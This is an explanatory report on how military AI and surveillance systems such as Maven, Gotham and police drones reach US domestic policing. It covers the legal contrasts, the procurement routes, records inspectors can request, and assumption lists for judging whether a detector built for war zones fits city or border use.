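# Military AI Systems in Domestic Policing: What Fails in the Transfer and Which Controls Have Worked

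## What changes when a military AI system is used at home

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, merges sensor and intelligence data for the American military and helps it choose targets. In the war with Iran, it helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). US Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for North America, uses the same software for its work on the US border, as the Army's chief data officer, David Markowitz, explained in Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing* (2025).

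The border work is a transfer, meaning that a system, its code or its method moves from military use abroad to police, border or other domestic use. The armed forces can still run a system after its transfer. The military runs Maven at Northern Command, and Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reported that the command's leader listed targeting information among the data he wanted to share through it. The move changes whose records the system holds. Markowitz said the command's version takes in police and Homeland Security data that the Army "could never legally have access to", because a joint command works under different legal authorities.

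A transfer control is any rule, vote, test, contract term or court order that blocks a transfer or sets conditions on it. Examples include a city council's vote on police drones and a seller's contract clause forbidding some use of its software.

### Which systems count as AI

Which systems an inspector counts as AI depends on the definition used. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian practice, follows the OECD and includes any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence physical or virtual surroundings. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to learn from data and improve its own behaviour. A fixed formula that scores people by their arrest records is therefore AI only under the OECD definition. That definition is better for judging transfers from military to police use, because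 a bad score can send police to the wrong home whether or not the system learns.

The systems fall into roughly six kinds:

- Object detection marks vehicles, weapons or people in images from a camera or another sensor.
- Face matching compares a face with a store of labelled photographs and returns likely names.
- Ranking software scores people and puts them in order of suspected risk or interest.
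- Data fusion merges records from many sources, so that an analyst can search people, places and events together.
- Autonomous flight lets a drone navigate or follow something with little or no steering.
- Language models draft reports, summarise files and answer questions in ordinary English.

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. This is good advice when military systems are transferred to domestic use. A face matcher does harm when it returns the wrong person, but a data-fusion platform can do harm even when all its records are correct, by making it easy to look up someone whom nobody had grounds to investigate. Sellers also combine several kinds of system in one product. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it, combines image analysis, text analysis,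 automatic alerts and a plain-English query tool, and a good test result for one of those parts does not show how well the others work.

Much of the record on transfers, though, concerns equipment with little or no AI in it. Cell-site simulators, often called Stingrays, imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identity and location. Responsible Statecraft's *Military contractors find big profits in war-to-homeland pipeline* traces them from military design through Iraq and Afghanistan to American police departments. In 2016 Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot when they used one to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper (Har and Lauer 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). Another large part of the record concerns the 1033 program, which gives surplus military property to police agencies.

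That record is useful evidence of how equipment reaches a police force, whether anyone outside the force hears of it, and which rules hold once it is there, because a Stingray and a face matcher may well pass through the same purchasing office. It cannot show how often a given piece of software errs, and it probably understates the scale of surveillance possible with AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* stresses how sharply AI cuts the cost and labour of surveillance. The cost of staff used to limit how much surveillance police could do, even without a written rule, and cheap analysis removes that limit.

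### Four differences at home

| | War abroad | Policing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in view | Enemy forces, often mixed in with civilians | Residents, nearly all of them suspected of nothing |
| What force is lawful | Soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status | Officers may use only the force that a particular person's conduct makes necessary |
| How information may be gathered | Armed forces collect widely, usually without a judge | The Constitution and statutes limit searches, and many searches need a warrant |
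| Who can object | Mainly commanders and military investigators | Defendants, residents, judges, elected councils and inspectors |

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, assumes that armies use force to defeat each other. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on an expert meeting convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes its rules on using force. The law presumes a military need to use force against a legitimate target. Civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, but an attack that will also harm them is disproportionate only if that harm, which does not include the loss of the target's own life, would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

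Police use-of-force law ties force to the threat a particular person poses at that moment. Under the international standards summarised in the ICRC's *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations*, officers may use force only when other means fail or have no prospect of working. They must use the minimum necessary, and may fire only to counter an imminent or grave threat to life or physical integrity. They must weigh the suspect's life as well as the lives of bystanders. Some of these standards come from treaties and others from UN principles that do not bind states. An American court would judge an officer chiefly by US constitutional and state law.

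Gaggioli's experts considered the case of a fighter who is asleep and alone. Under the rules of war, soldiers may generally attack him. Under police rules, officers must arrest him if they can, because he poses no imminent threat. The experts were discussing conflicts in which both sets of rules apply, and lawyers dispute where the line between them falls. In a country at peace, as Gaggioli notes, this dispute does not arise because the rules of war apply only in armed conflict. So when software correctly identifies someone as a member of an armed group, a soldier has the most important fact for deciding whether to use force, but a police officer still has little basis for that decision.

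Rules of engagement are a military command's orders on when and against whom its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law requires. *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts on the Rules on the Use of Force*, an article in the *Netherlands International Law Review*, examines what happens to these rules when a force moves from fighting to law enforcement or back. It pays particular attention to necessity and proportionality, which mean different things in the two settings. A buyer who finds "proportionate use" in a manual written for soldiers should ask which meaning its writers intended.

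The main American rule on gathering information is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police need a warrant for many searches, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause. An aircrew filming a foreign valley in wartime needs neither a warrant nor probable cause. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* traces the amendment partly to the British army's abuses against American colonists, so its drafters had searches by soldiers in mind, among other things.

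The military and police still share information. A section of the U.S. Code, *Use of information collected during military operations*, allows the Secretary of Defense to give police any information that may be relevant to a violation of the law, if forces collected it in the normal course of training or operations. At Northern Command, a military system also receives records from police agencies.

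The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The act has large gaps. The Brennan Center, which wants Congress to tighten it, counts 26 statutes that authorise the military to enforce the law in certain circumstances, the most important being the Insurrection Act. The Posse Comitatus Act also rarely covers National Guard members, who usually answer to a state governor.

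The act's more important limit for anyone judging a transfer is that it restricts what troops do but does not cover equipment, so a police department that buys a battlefield platform on the open market does not breach it. A companion chapter of the U.S. Code, *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2023), covers military equipment, facilities, training and advice for police. *Restriction on Direct Participation by Military Personnel*, a section of that chapter, requires the Secretary of Defense to make rules that keep troops from taking a direct part in searches, seizures or arrests. As a result, troops and police divide the work at the Mexican border, where a military task force runs a Sentinel radar in support of Border Patrol's law enforcement, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army enhances border security through interoperability and unique capabilities*.

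Software makes that division harder to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, courts find a breach when the armed forces perform tasks that belong to an organ of civil government, or tasks assigned to them solely for civilian government's purposes. Passing on a radar track looks like support. If a military unit runs the program that decides which travellers Border Patrol should stop, the unit makes no arrests but does much of the investigative work. The act contains no definition of law enforcement that would settle whether this is a breach.

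People have more ways to object when a system is used at home, at least on paper. After a death caused by police, international standards call for a prompt and independent investigation in which the victim's family takes part. The law of armed conflict has no equally broad duty. Defendants can challenge evidence, and voters can replace a council. But the Posse Comitatus Act itself gives residents little recourse. The Congressional Research Service knows of only a handful of prosecutions under it and writes that compliance is "ordinarily the result of military self-restraint". People also have to know about a search to contest it, and someone whose name came up in a database query but who was never charged will usually not know.

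### The case for transfers and the case against

Police and sellers argue for drones mainly by citing faster response times. According to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026), a pilot programme in Oceanside, California, that sent drones to emergency calls halved response times for top-priority calls, and the city's police then added two more drones. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Axon agreed in November 2026 to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, and that Axon says agencies using them have cut priority response times by as much as 65%. Many police also say that the minutes saved will save lives.

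Cost and experience are also reasons to adopt military systems. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, and a border agency or a city can hope for similar savings from a product whose development someone else has largely paid for. An official quoted by the U.S. Army calls the combination of Army and Border Patrol equipment "exceptionally effective".

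These claims deserve some weight, but less than their proponents give them. "As much as 65%" describes the best result, and it comes from the company selling the drones. Oceanside's figure comes from one pilot program. Response time also measures only how quickly the drone arrives. An early view of a fire or a shooting may well save someone, but a council should want to know what officers did differently with that view.

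Critics say that military methods are entering domestic use along with military products. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) describes a growing use of private contractors to surveil and kill both abroad and at home. Privacy International's *Investigating dual-use technology* (October 2026) finds that technology companies are more deeply embedded in military systems than before and that militarisation is spreading faster through society. Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is putting tens of billions of dollars into new technology, and warns that military AI without oversight could endanger civil liberties and lives.

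Responsible Statecraft reports that a Stingray can intercept data from every phone in an area, including those of people who are not suspected of anything. It also reports that US Customs and Border Protection flew the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone the military has used for lethal strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq, to support federal law enforcement during protests in Los Angeles in 2025. Its third example is Skydio, which got many police officers to promote its drones. They tested the product, recommended it to other departments and in some cases appeared in its advertising, so a recommendation from another department may be part of the company's sales effort.

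Supporters and critics often talk past each other because both give too much weight to a system's military past, which supporters treat as proof that it works and critics treat as a taint. Wood and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use matter far more. A drone model that flew over Ukraine can also find a lost hiker, but its success in Ukraine is poor evidence that it will be accurate or lawful over a street in Ohio. Critics have a stronger case when they object to a particular use, such as filming a protest, than when they object to a system's military past.

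Military systems often have mixed origins, because technology also moves from civilian to military use. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes how facial recognition grew out of decades of open academic research before police, border agencies and armed forces adopted it. Clearview AI built its face-search service from photographs scraped from the internet, including a claimed 2 billion from Russian social media, and offered it to Ukraine in wartime. The Pentagon's main portal for AI tools offers products from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Stanley calls the department "a commercial-first organization". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for soldiers and rescue workers, concludes that data, algorithms and categories move between civil and military uses, and that designers must build in limits on a system's purpose from the start. A police force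 may therefore be buying a civilian product that has since been used by the military, with changes from each stage still in the code.

### When a control has worked

A transfer control has worked if it stopped or changed a use, survived a change of government, and was not bypassed.

The Posse Comitatus Act is a control on transfers whenever troops operate the system, and its record is mixed. A federal judge ruled that the deployment of National Guard troops and Marines in Los Angeles violated the act and ordered the Trump administration to end the deployment, but such a ruling counts as a change of use only when the troops' work changes. The act has lasted through every administration since 1878. Lesser rules are more fragile. In 2018 the Defense Department repealed a regulation that claimed an inherent power to use troops to protect federal property, but the Trump administration still argued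 for that power in the Los Angeles case.

The act's greatest weakness is that it can be bypassed. The Justice Department has for years maintained that the District of Columbia's National Guard, which the president controls, can work in a status that the act does not reach. The act also does not cover state Guard units that carry out missions at the president's request and on federal pay while formally remaining under their governors. The Brennan Center reports that both Trump administrations used these routes to put Guard troops in Washington. Software makes a bypass easier, since a police force barred from owning a system can ask a neighbouring force, a contractor or a federal partner to run the search and send back the result.

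## Tracing how a military system reached a police force

Military equipment and software reach American police by six main routes: free surplus, discounted purchase, federal grants, loans, direct help from the armed forces, and ordinary sales by companies that also supply the military. The route largely determines who had to approve the system and what records an inspector can find afterwards. Surplus transfers are the best documented, but they are mostly clothing, tools and vehicles. Software usually arrives by another route.

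### Free surplus: the 1033 program

In the defence act for fiscal years 1990 and 1991, Congress first allowed the Pentagon to give excess property to police, as part of the war on drugs. The act for fiscal year 1997 made the power permanent and added counter-terrorism as a purpose. The 1033 program is named after a section of that act. Withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan later left the armed forces with more to give away, and in 2013 police received property worth $449 million.

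The Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply agency, runs the program. According to the agency's *LESO Public Information*, the program has transferred over $8.4 billion worth of equipment since it began, including $164 million in fiscal year 2025, and more than 8,800 police agencies have enrolled. These sums are what the military originally paid, in many cases decades ago, so they overstate what the equipment is worth now. The agency's list of its main accomplishments for 2025 gives a lower total for the year, just over $123 million, for some 96,000 items that went to more than 461 agencies.

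The Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs* and its application page, the Defense Logistics Agency's *Join the 1033 Program*, set out how a police force gets an item:

1. The governor appoints a state coordinator, and the state signs an agreement with the Defense Logistics Agency.
2. The force applies to the coordinator and signs a state plan containing the program's rules. It needs at least one full-time paid officer, and its officers must have the power of arrest.
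3. Once admitted, the force searches an online inventory and files a request explaining how it will use each item.
4. The coordinator judges whether the request suits the force's size and mission. If the coordinator approves, the agency's Law Enforcement Support Office reviews the request as well.
5. The force gets the item free but pays for shipping, storage, upkeep and any eventual return.

Stricter rules apply to "controlled property", military items such as small arms, night-vision equipment, and vehicles or aircraft stripped of their military technology. The police force must certify that its city council, mayor or other local authority has authorised the request, and that the force has published rules for using the item. The Pentagon remains the owner and can take the item back. In 2019, however, 92% of the property transferred was ordinary goods such as office equipment, tools and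 sleeping bags.

Transfers through the 1033 program are better documented than those through the other routes. Every state must count its 1033 property once a year and inspect at least 8% of the agencies that hold any. Federal staff visit each participating state every other year. The Defense Logistics Agency publishes a quarterly spreadsheet of what each force holds.

Military surplus is becoming harder to trace, though. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to give police more surplus, and *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026) describes how the Defense Logistics Agency responded. In August 2025 the agency moved police ahead of the other outside programs that compete for surplus, such as those for firefighters and schools, so only military units now come before them. In October it began transferring ownership of most ordinary goods immediately instead of tracking them for a year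 first. In March 2026 it signed over two small arms to a Michigan sheriff's office, the first guns it had fully transferred to a non-federal force. Police hold about 40,000 more on loan, and the Michigan transfer is a test for a wider handover.

Items drop out of the federal database when the police force becomes their owner. This saves police a lot of paperwork, and items such as street sweepers don't need a federal record, but it also means the quarterly spreadsheet shows only part of what a force has received. The support office has trouble with its own records too. In DPAS's *Property Allocation Research* (2026), a request for a change to the Pentagon's property-accounting software, the office asks for a better way to research past transfers because it risks giving some forces too much.

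### Why software mostly avoids the surplus route

The section of the U.S. Code behind the program covers "excess personal property", which in practice means objects that military units have turned in. Software rarely becomes excess because the armed forces usually license it, while the company keeps the code, updates it and sells licences to others. When a unit stops using the software, it has nothing to turn in, and a police force can buy the next version from the company without asking the Pentagon for surplus.

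The Army's contract with Anduril, which makes AI software, sensors and autonomous weapons, shows how the military now buys such products. Privacy International reports that the contract, awarded in March 2026 and worth up to $20 billion, covers the company's current and future commercial technology, including its Lattice software. It replaced more than 120 separate purchases. When software keeps changing under one contract, its move from military to police use cannot be traced to a single delivery.

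Police also don't receive most of the software inside surplus machines, because the Defense Logistics Agency removes specifically military technology, such as communications equipment, from aircraft and vehicles before handing them over. Police receive surplus computers, but as office equipment. So an inspector who searches the 1033 records for an AI system will usually find nothing, even if the force uses one every day.

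### Discounted purchase: the 1122 program

Section 1122 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1994 lets state and local governments buy police equipment through federal channels at the federal government's bulk prices. At first they could buy only for counter-drug work. The act for fiscal year 2009 added homeland security and emergency response, which together cover much of police work.

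The police force starts by choosing an item, which it pays for itself. A state point of contact appointed by the governor then confirms that the item is for one of the three approved purposes and that the money is available. For products on the main federal purchasing schedule, this official sends the order and payment directly to the contractor, according to the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying. Each order must include a sentence naming the program, its purposes and the state official. The GSA's procedure does not include approval by a city council, so the council may see only a line in the police budget.

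The Army has overall charge of the 1122 program, and the U.S. Army's *What is the 1122 Program* describes a steering committee that includes the Army, the GSA, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Justice Department. None of them publishes a list of purchases like the one for 1033. The National Police Funding Database's *Military Equipment* leaves 1122 out of its figures because there is no federal requirement to report purchases. Some records exist at state level. MuckRock's *Purchases by Delaware under the 1122 Program*, a public-records request, cites the program's guide, which requires police forces to send usage reports and purchase orders to the state point of contact within 30 days. The Army receives annual spending totals, which would not show that a particular force had bought a particular system.

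Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, a group that campaigns against the program, tried to assemble the missing list. The Center for International Policy's *Military Spending Monitor* (2025) reports that the group sent requests to 125 jurisdictions and got data from 19 of them. In that data, 650 agencies, about 95% of them police or sheriffs, spent $126.87 million, 63% of it on vehicles. The group's *Waging War, Wasting Funds* puts spending on surveillance technology at $8 million.

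At least one of those purchases was surveillance software. The Intercept's *An Obscure Military Program Helps Local Cops Buy Armored Cars and Spyware* (2025) reports that Texas's Department of Public Safety bought a $1.5 million licence for its intelligence and counter-terrorism unit. The group's co-founder, Lillian Mauldin, told The Intercept that her best guess for total spending was more than $500 million. The $126.87 million comes from governments' own purchasing data and is a reasonable minimum. The larger figure is extrapolated from the few places that answered. Nobody can check it while the Army withholds its data, and a request the group filed with the Army about three years earlier was still unanswered.

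### Federal grants

A police force with a grant chooses a product on the open market, and the federal government pays for it. The Defense Logistics Agency lists several sources of this funding, including homeland security grants, Justice Department grants and shares of seized assets.

Police forces can get counter-drone equipment through a federal grant programme. According to FEMA's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Grant Program Fact Sheet* (2025), the Federal Emergency Management Agency has $500 million to give out over two years. The first half favoured places hosting the 2026 World Cup and the country's 250th-anniversary events, and the second is open to every state. A police force must apply through a state agency, which scores the proposal and forwards it to FEMA. FEMA checks and scores it again, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decision. The state must pass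 on at least 97% of the money to local or tribal governments, though it can keep up to 20% for equipment that serves state police or the whole state.

The grants can pay for software that merges data from several sensors, and for subscriptions, including "surveillance as a service and data as a service". Of the 100 points available to a proposal, 50 are for supporting a major event, 30 for the ability to stop a drone, and two for training and operator readiness. The scoring sheet has no line for a product's military history or for how often it raises a false alarm, so a force can win a grant without checking either.

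Police who want to jam, seize or intercept drones need FBI training and must work under a federal agency with the authority to do so. Police who only detect and track drones do not need that training. This makes sense for aviation safety, since a jammed drone can fall on someone, but it also means that surveillance and identification get less scrutiny than interception.

The Pentagon helps police use this route. A military counter-drone unit, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, helped police access the first $250 million, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months*. The same unit runs an online marketplace for military units, police and allied forces. Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Upgrades Counter-Drone Marketplace, Links It to FMS Fast Lane* that the Pentagon is adding a way for buyers to review test results before they order. These results would be more useful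 than a sales brochure, provided that police buyers read them and ask where the tests took place.

Grants can weaken local control even when the federal paperwork is in order. A report in the Community Resource Hub's collection uses cases from Seattle, Oakland and San Diego to explain how police bought surveillance equipment with federal money without elected leaders realising it. A council that watches its own spending closely may still miss a system that costs the city nothing in the first year, and learn of it only when the grant runs out and the police ask for money to renew the subscription.

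### Loans and direct military support

Loans can leave almost no record, because the item stays on the lender's inventory and the borrower buys nothing. Police in Davis, California, have shared a mine-resistant armoured vehicle with the university's campus police. Usually the borrowing force asks and a senior officer of the lending force agrees, often under a standing mutual-aid agreement. The two forces also settle who covers the costs. If the property came through the 1033 program, the force holding it needs the Defense Logistics Agency's approval before transferring it. Federal bodies also lend to each other, and the military has lent border officers a counter-drone laser.

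An agency can borrow software by sharing another agency's login or having that agency run a search for it. The borrower then has no equipment or licence to show an inspector, so the best evidence is the lender's log of who searched for what.

With direct support, the military keeps possession or control of the system. Federal law on military support for police lets the Secretary of Defense make equipment available to civilian officers and have troops operate some of it. The civilian agency generally reimburses the Pentagon, unless the support is part of normal training or operations or benefits the forces about as much as training would. For the 2026 World Cup, the Pentagon paid through Task Force 401, which committed $100 million for mobile counter-drone equipment to protect stadiums and fan zones in 11 cities, according to Joint Base San Antonio, and worked with police to provide it.

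Those cities could also get FEMA grants for the same kind of equipment. Two similar sensors outside one stadium might therefore have had different owners and different rules on who could keep the recordings. The city would hold the documents for the sensor it bought, while the Pentagon would hold most of those for the one it owned.

### One product for two markets

The remaining route is an ordinary sale. The police force picks the product, gets the approvals its usual purchasing rules require, and pays from the local budget or a grant. Federal officials need not be involved.

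Palantir's Gotham, a data-fusion platform, moved from military to police use. According to Responsible Statecraft, Palantir released it in 2008 and promoted it as intelligence software for defence and counter-terrorism. It was piloted in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars to predict where enemies would use improvised explosives. Palantir also marketed it to police, so it could reach them without the Pentagon declaring anything surplus. Hundreds of American police departments can now use it. In spring 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the company a $30 million contract for similar software to help track undocumented immigrants.

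The departments that "can use" Palantir's software may outnumber those that have contracts with the company. If a county or a regional intelligence centre buys a licence and gives its neighbours access, a small department can use the software without its own contract. A count of contracts would then understate how far use has spread, and a small department could truthfully say that it had never bought the software.

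Free trials cause a similar problem. Responsible Statecraft reports that many contractors offer police and border agencies extensive pilot programmes and early test versions. A force can use a system for months before there is a contract to approve. By then its officers may be used to it, and the council has to decide whether to take it away.

### Three levels of origin

"Battlefield-tested" can mean three quite different things, and an inspector should find out which one applies before giving the phrase any weight:

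- Same item: the police have the very object that the military used, and a serial number or a transfer document proves it.
- Same product or code: the police have another copy of what the military used, and the model and version numbers match.
- Same company or method: the police have something different, from a maker that also supplies the military or with a technique that the military also uses.

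A police force that receives a surplus armoured vehicle from Iraq has the same vehicle the military used, so its repair history is directly relevant, except for any parts the Pentagon removed before the transfer. Police get very little AI software as military surplus, so for software the question is usually whether they have the same product as the military.

The MQ-9 Reaper is a fairly clear case of the military and a law enforcement agency using the same product. US Customs and Border Protection buys its own from the manufacturer, General Atomics, under a 2022 contract worth up to $528 million. Years of military flying are good evidence that the aircraft works, since an engine does much the same job wherever it flies, but they are much weaker evidence for any software that classifies people in the aircraft's video.

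Gotham is harder to classify because, although its name has stayed the same since 2008, a police force that buys it today gets many years of later changes and uses its own data and settings. It counts as the same product only if Palantir can show which parts of the code the military used and what has changed since. ICE's contract was for "similar software", which counts only as software from the same company until someone documents shared code. Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, but a shared maker is not enough to treat Maven's record in the war with Iran as evidence for Gotham.

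For Skydio's drones, "battlefield-tested" is often only marketing. More than 1,000 American police and security agencies use them, and Brooklyn Park in Minnesota has a $4.6 million contract. Responsible Statecraft says that Skydio drones have been used in combat in Gaza and Ukraine, but not which models or how they performed. For a city that buys a different model, or the same model with different software, this shows only that the company has military customers. The article also says that some contractors make major changes to their products for the commercial market, so a buyer cannot assume that even the same model matches the military version.

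Teal Drones has a stronger claim, at least on paper. Ukrainian pilots have used its Teal 2 for reconnaissance, and in 2023 Customs and Border Protection gave the company a $1.8 million contract to provide the same abilities to border agents. If the contract names the Teal 2, an inspector can treat it as the same product and ask for its record in Ukraine. But even after a year of combat use, no one will know how often a drone was wrong unless someone counted its mistakes.

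### What to ask for

| Route | Documents to request |
|---|---|
| 1033 surplus | The force's application and state plan; the justification for each item; the local authority's approval and the published rules on use, for controlled property; DD Form 1348-1A, the military's release and receipt form; transfer, return and inventory-adjustment papers; the latest compliance review |
| 1122 purchase | The order with its required sentence; the usage report and purchase order sent to the state; the contractor's invoice; the licence, for software |
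| Federal grant | The investment justification, with its stated need, goals and budget; the state's scores; the award and its conditions; test results the force saw before buying; FBI training records, for equipment that stops drones |
| Loan | The written agreement or mutual-aid request; serial numbers and dates; the lender's inventory; search logs and a list of user accounts, for software |
| Direct military support | The civilian agency's request; the military approval; the terms of payment; a statement of who operated the system and who kept the data |
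| Ordinary sale | The contract and every amendment; any trial agreement; the licence; the model and version numbers; a list of other agencies with access |

The 1033 program's records are the easiest to demand by name because the program's rules require them. MuckRock's *1033 Program Compliance Reviews* quotes Connecticut's state plan, under which reviewers check the release form for every item on a police force's inventory, weapons documents, and any reports of lost or stolen property.

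To trace software, an inspector should start by asking officers which programs they log in to, then ask the finance office which of those the force pays for. Any program the force does not pay for has probably come through a grant, a trial or another agency's licence. The inspector can then ask the seller for the version history and the military test reports behind any claim about combat. If the seller will not provide them, the buyer should assume that the police system and the one used in combat have only their maker in common.

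## Listing what the system took for granted in the field

A detector that reliably finds vehicles in a desert can miss most of them in a town, even with the same code. Its safety depends on its context of use, meaning the people who operate it, the task they give it, the equipment around it, and the places and people they point it at. Moving it from the military to a border agency or a city changes nearly all of these at once.

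One problem is distribution shift, in which live data differ from the data developers used for training or testing. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Heslinga, 2026) calls this domain shift and gives camouflage as an example. A detector trained on uncamouflaged military vehicles will probably do much worse on camouflaged ones, because camouflage hides visual cues and lowers the contrast with the background. The use of an alert can also change, even if the images don't. A soldier may use an alert to decide where to look next, while a police officer uses the same alert as a reason to stop a car, so a detector that is equally accurate in both settings can do harm in only one of them.

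A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. A case for watching a supply road in a war zone does not cover watching a city street, because the use has changed. Writing an assumption list takes little work and is a way to start a new safety case. The list records the assumptions the system relied on about people, targets, errors, operators and surroundings where it was first used, so that someone can check each one against the new setting.

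### Ariane 5 and the number that no longer fitted

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. One part of the software aligns the sensors before launch and has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that launch teams could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature. The board presumed that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

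During those 40 seconds the program calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, having reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit. The back-up unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down a fraction of a second later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

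The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In the full flight simulations, engineers replaced both units with software models, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, and it failed the same way.

The source code contained no explanation of why the variable was left unprotected, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to question it. The board wanted every mission-critical device to carry a "declaration of limitation", and it asked reviewers to identify all the implicit assumptions in the flight software. A police buyer needs much the same from a seller. If a city and its neighbour run the same detector and both get an alert, the second alert confirms very little, just as the back-up was useless.

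### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this mistake the portability trap, the failure to understand that an algorithm designed for one social context may mislead, err or do harm in another. They blame it partly on the culture of computer science, in which programmers value code that works anywhere. To a programmer, predicting who will default on a loan and who will commit another crime are both classification problems, so the same tool can do both.

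The paper is about fairness, and its main examples come from courts and hiring, but its argument also applies to policing. It takes an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had assumed different electrical standards and had not considered how villages might share a generator or pay for power.

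Retraining solves only part of the problem. Selbst and colleagues point out that the usual methods for adapting a model treat a new context as a change in the statistics of its inputs and labels. Retraining a detector on new images can help it recognize pickup trucks in Arizona, but it can't correct the assumption that driving one is grounds for a stop.

How people use the output matters too. A company may promise that a risk score will keep racial disparity below a certain level if judges apply its thresholds. But judges often depart from the scores, and if they do so more for some defendants than for others, the promised limit may not hold. The same problem can arise when officers act on some alerts and ignore others.

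### A worked assumption list

Suppose developers trained a detector on video from military drones over a rural war zone. It marks people and vehicles and flags possible threats. A border agency now wants to use it to find people crossing the border at night, and a city wants to use it on drones sent to emergency calls. The entries below describe a plausible system of this kind, not a particular product.

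| Assumption | In the field | What breaks at the border or in the city | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in view | Mostly adults, in small groups on open ground | Children, dense crowds, and people under trees or awnings look unlike the training video | Ground teams keep finding people the detector missed |
| Meaning of "target" | A member or vehicle of an enemy force | Police need grounds for a stop, or are looking for someone to rescue | Officers' reports give the alert itself as the reason for a stop |
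| Labels in the training data | Analysts labelled long objects as weapons and loaded pickups as threats | Residents carry tripods and shovels, and drive loaded pickups to work | The same harmless objects set off alerts again and again |
| Cost of each error | A missed attacker could kill soldiers, so the military accepted many false alarms | A false alarm can send armed officers to a resident | Officers make many stops and find little |
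| Presence of bystanders | Few, and a separate team checked for them before any strike | Bystanders fill nearly every frame | The marker jumps from one person to another, and stored video shows mostly uninvolved people |
| Operator training | Full-time image analysts, with a colleague to check | A dispatcher or patrol officer with a short course | Logs show operators accepting nearly every alert, or nearly none |
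| Time pressure | Troops under fire needed an answer in seconds | Officers can often wait, but the screen still pushes for a quick decision | Officers set off before anyone has looked at the video twice |
| Data retention | The military kept everything for later intelligence work | Privacy rules may require deletion, while a trial may require preservation | Old video of uncharged people turns up in searches, or a defendant's video has gone |
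| Chance to contest | None at the time | A defendant can ask why the system flagged them | Nobody can produce the model version, settings or original image |

The seller should fill in the second column, because only the seller and the military know how they built and used the detector. Officers who will work with it should help fill in the third, because they know local habits that an engineer at the company would probably not think to ask about, such as people in one neighbourhood sleeping on their roofs in summer or hunters crossing a certain ridge every November.

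Labels need checking because a broad label can hide a poor match. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests whether publicly available models can do a military task, and merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class. This suits the experiment because civilian training data rarely separate these vehicles. But a city could not tell from a high "vehicle" score whether the model can distinguish a bus from a troop carrier.

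The entry on which kind of error is worse usually comes down to one setting, the confidence threshold above which the detector raises an alert. A military unit that fears missing an attacker will set it low. A police force that keeps this threshold also adopts the military's judgement that missing an attacker is worse than raising a false alarm. The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how rare real targets are, and that effect has to be calculated separately.

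Several failures in the last column are easy to overlook, unlike the failure of Ariane 5, which happened in public within a minute of launch. When a detector misses a person, the operator sees only an empty field, and a resident whose video stays in an archive for years may never find out. Someone has to check for these failures deliberately, by sending a ground team to count people or by reading the logs.

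### How much accuracy detectors lose in new settings

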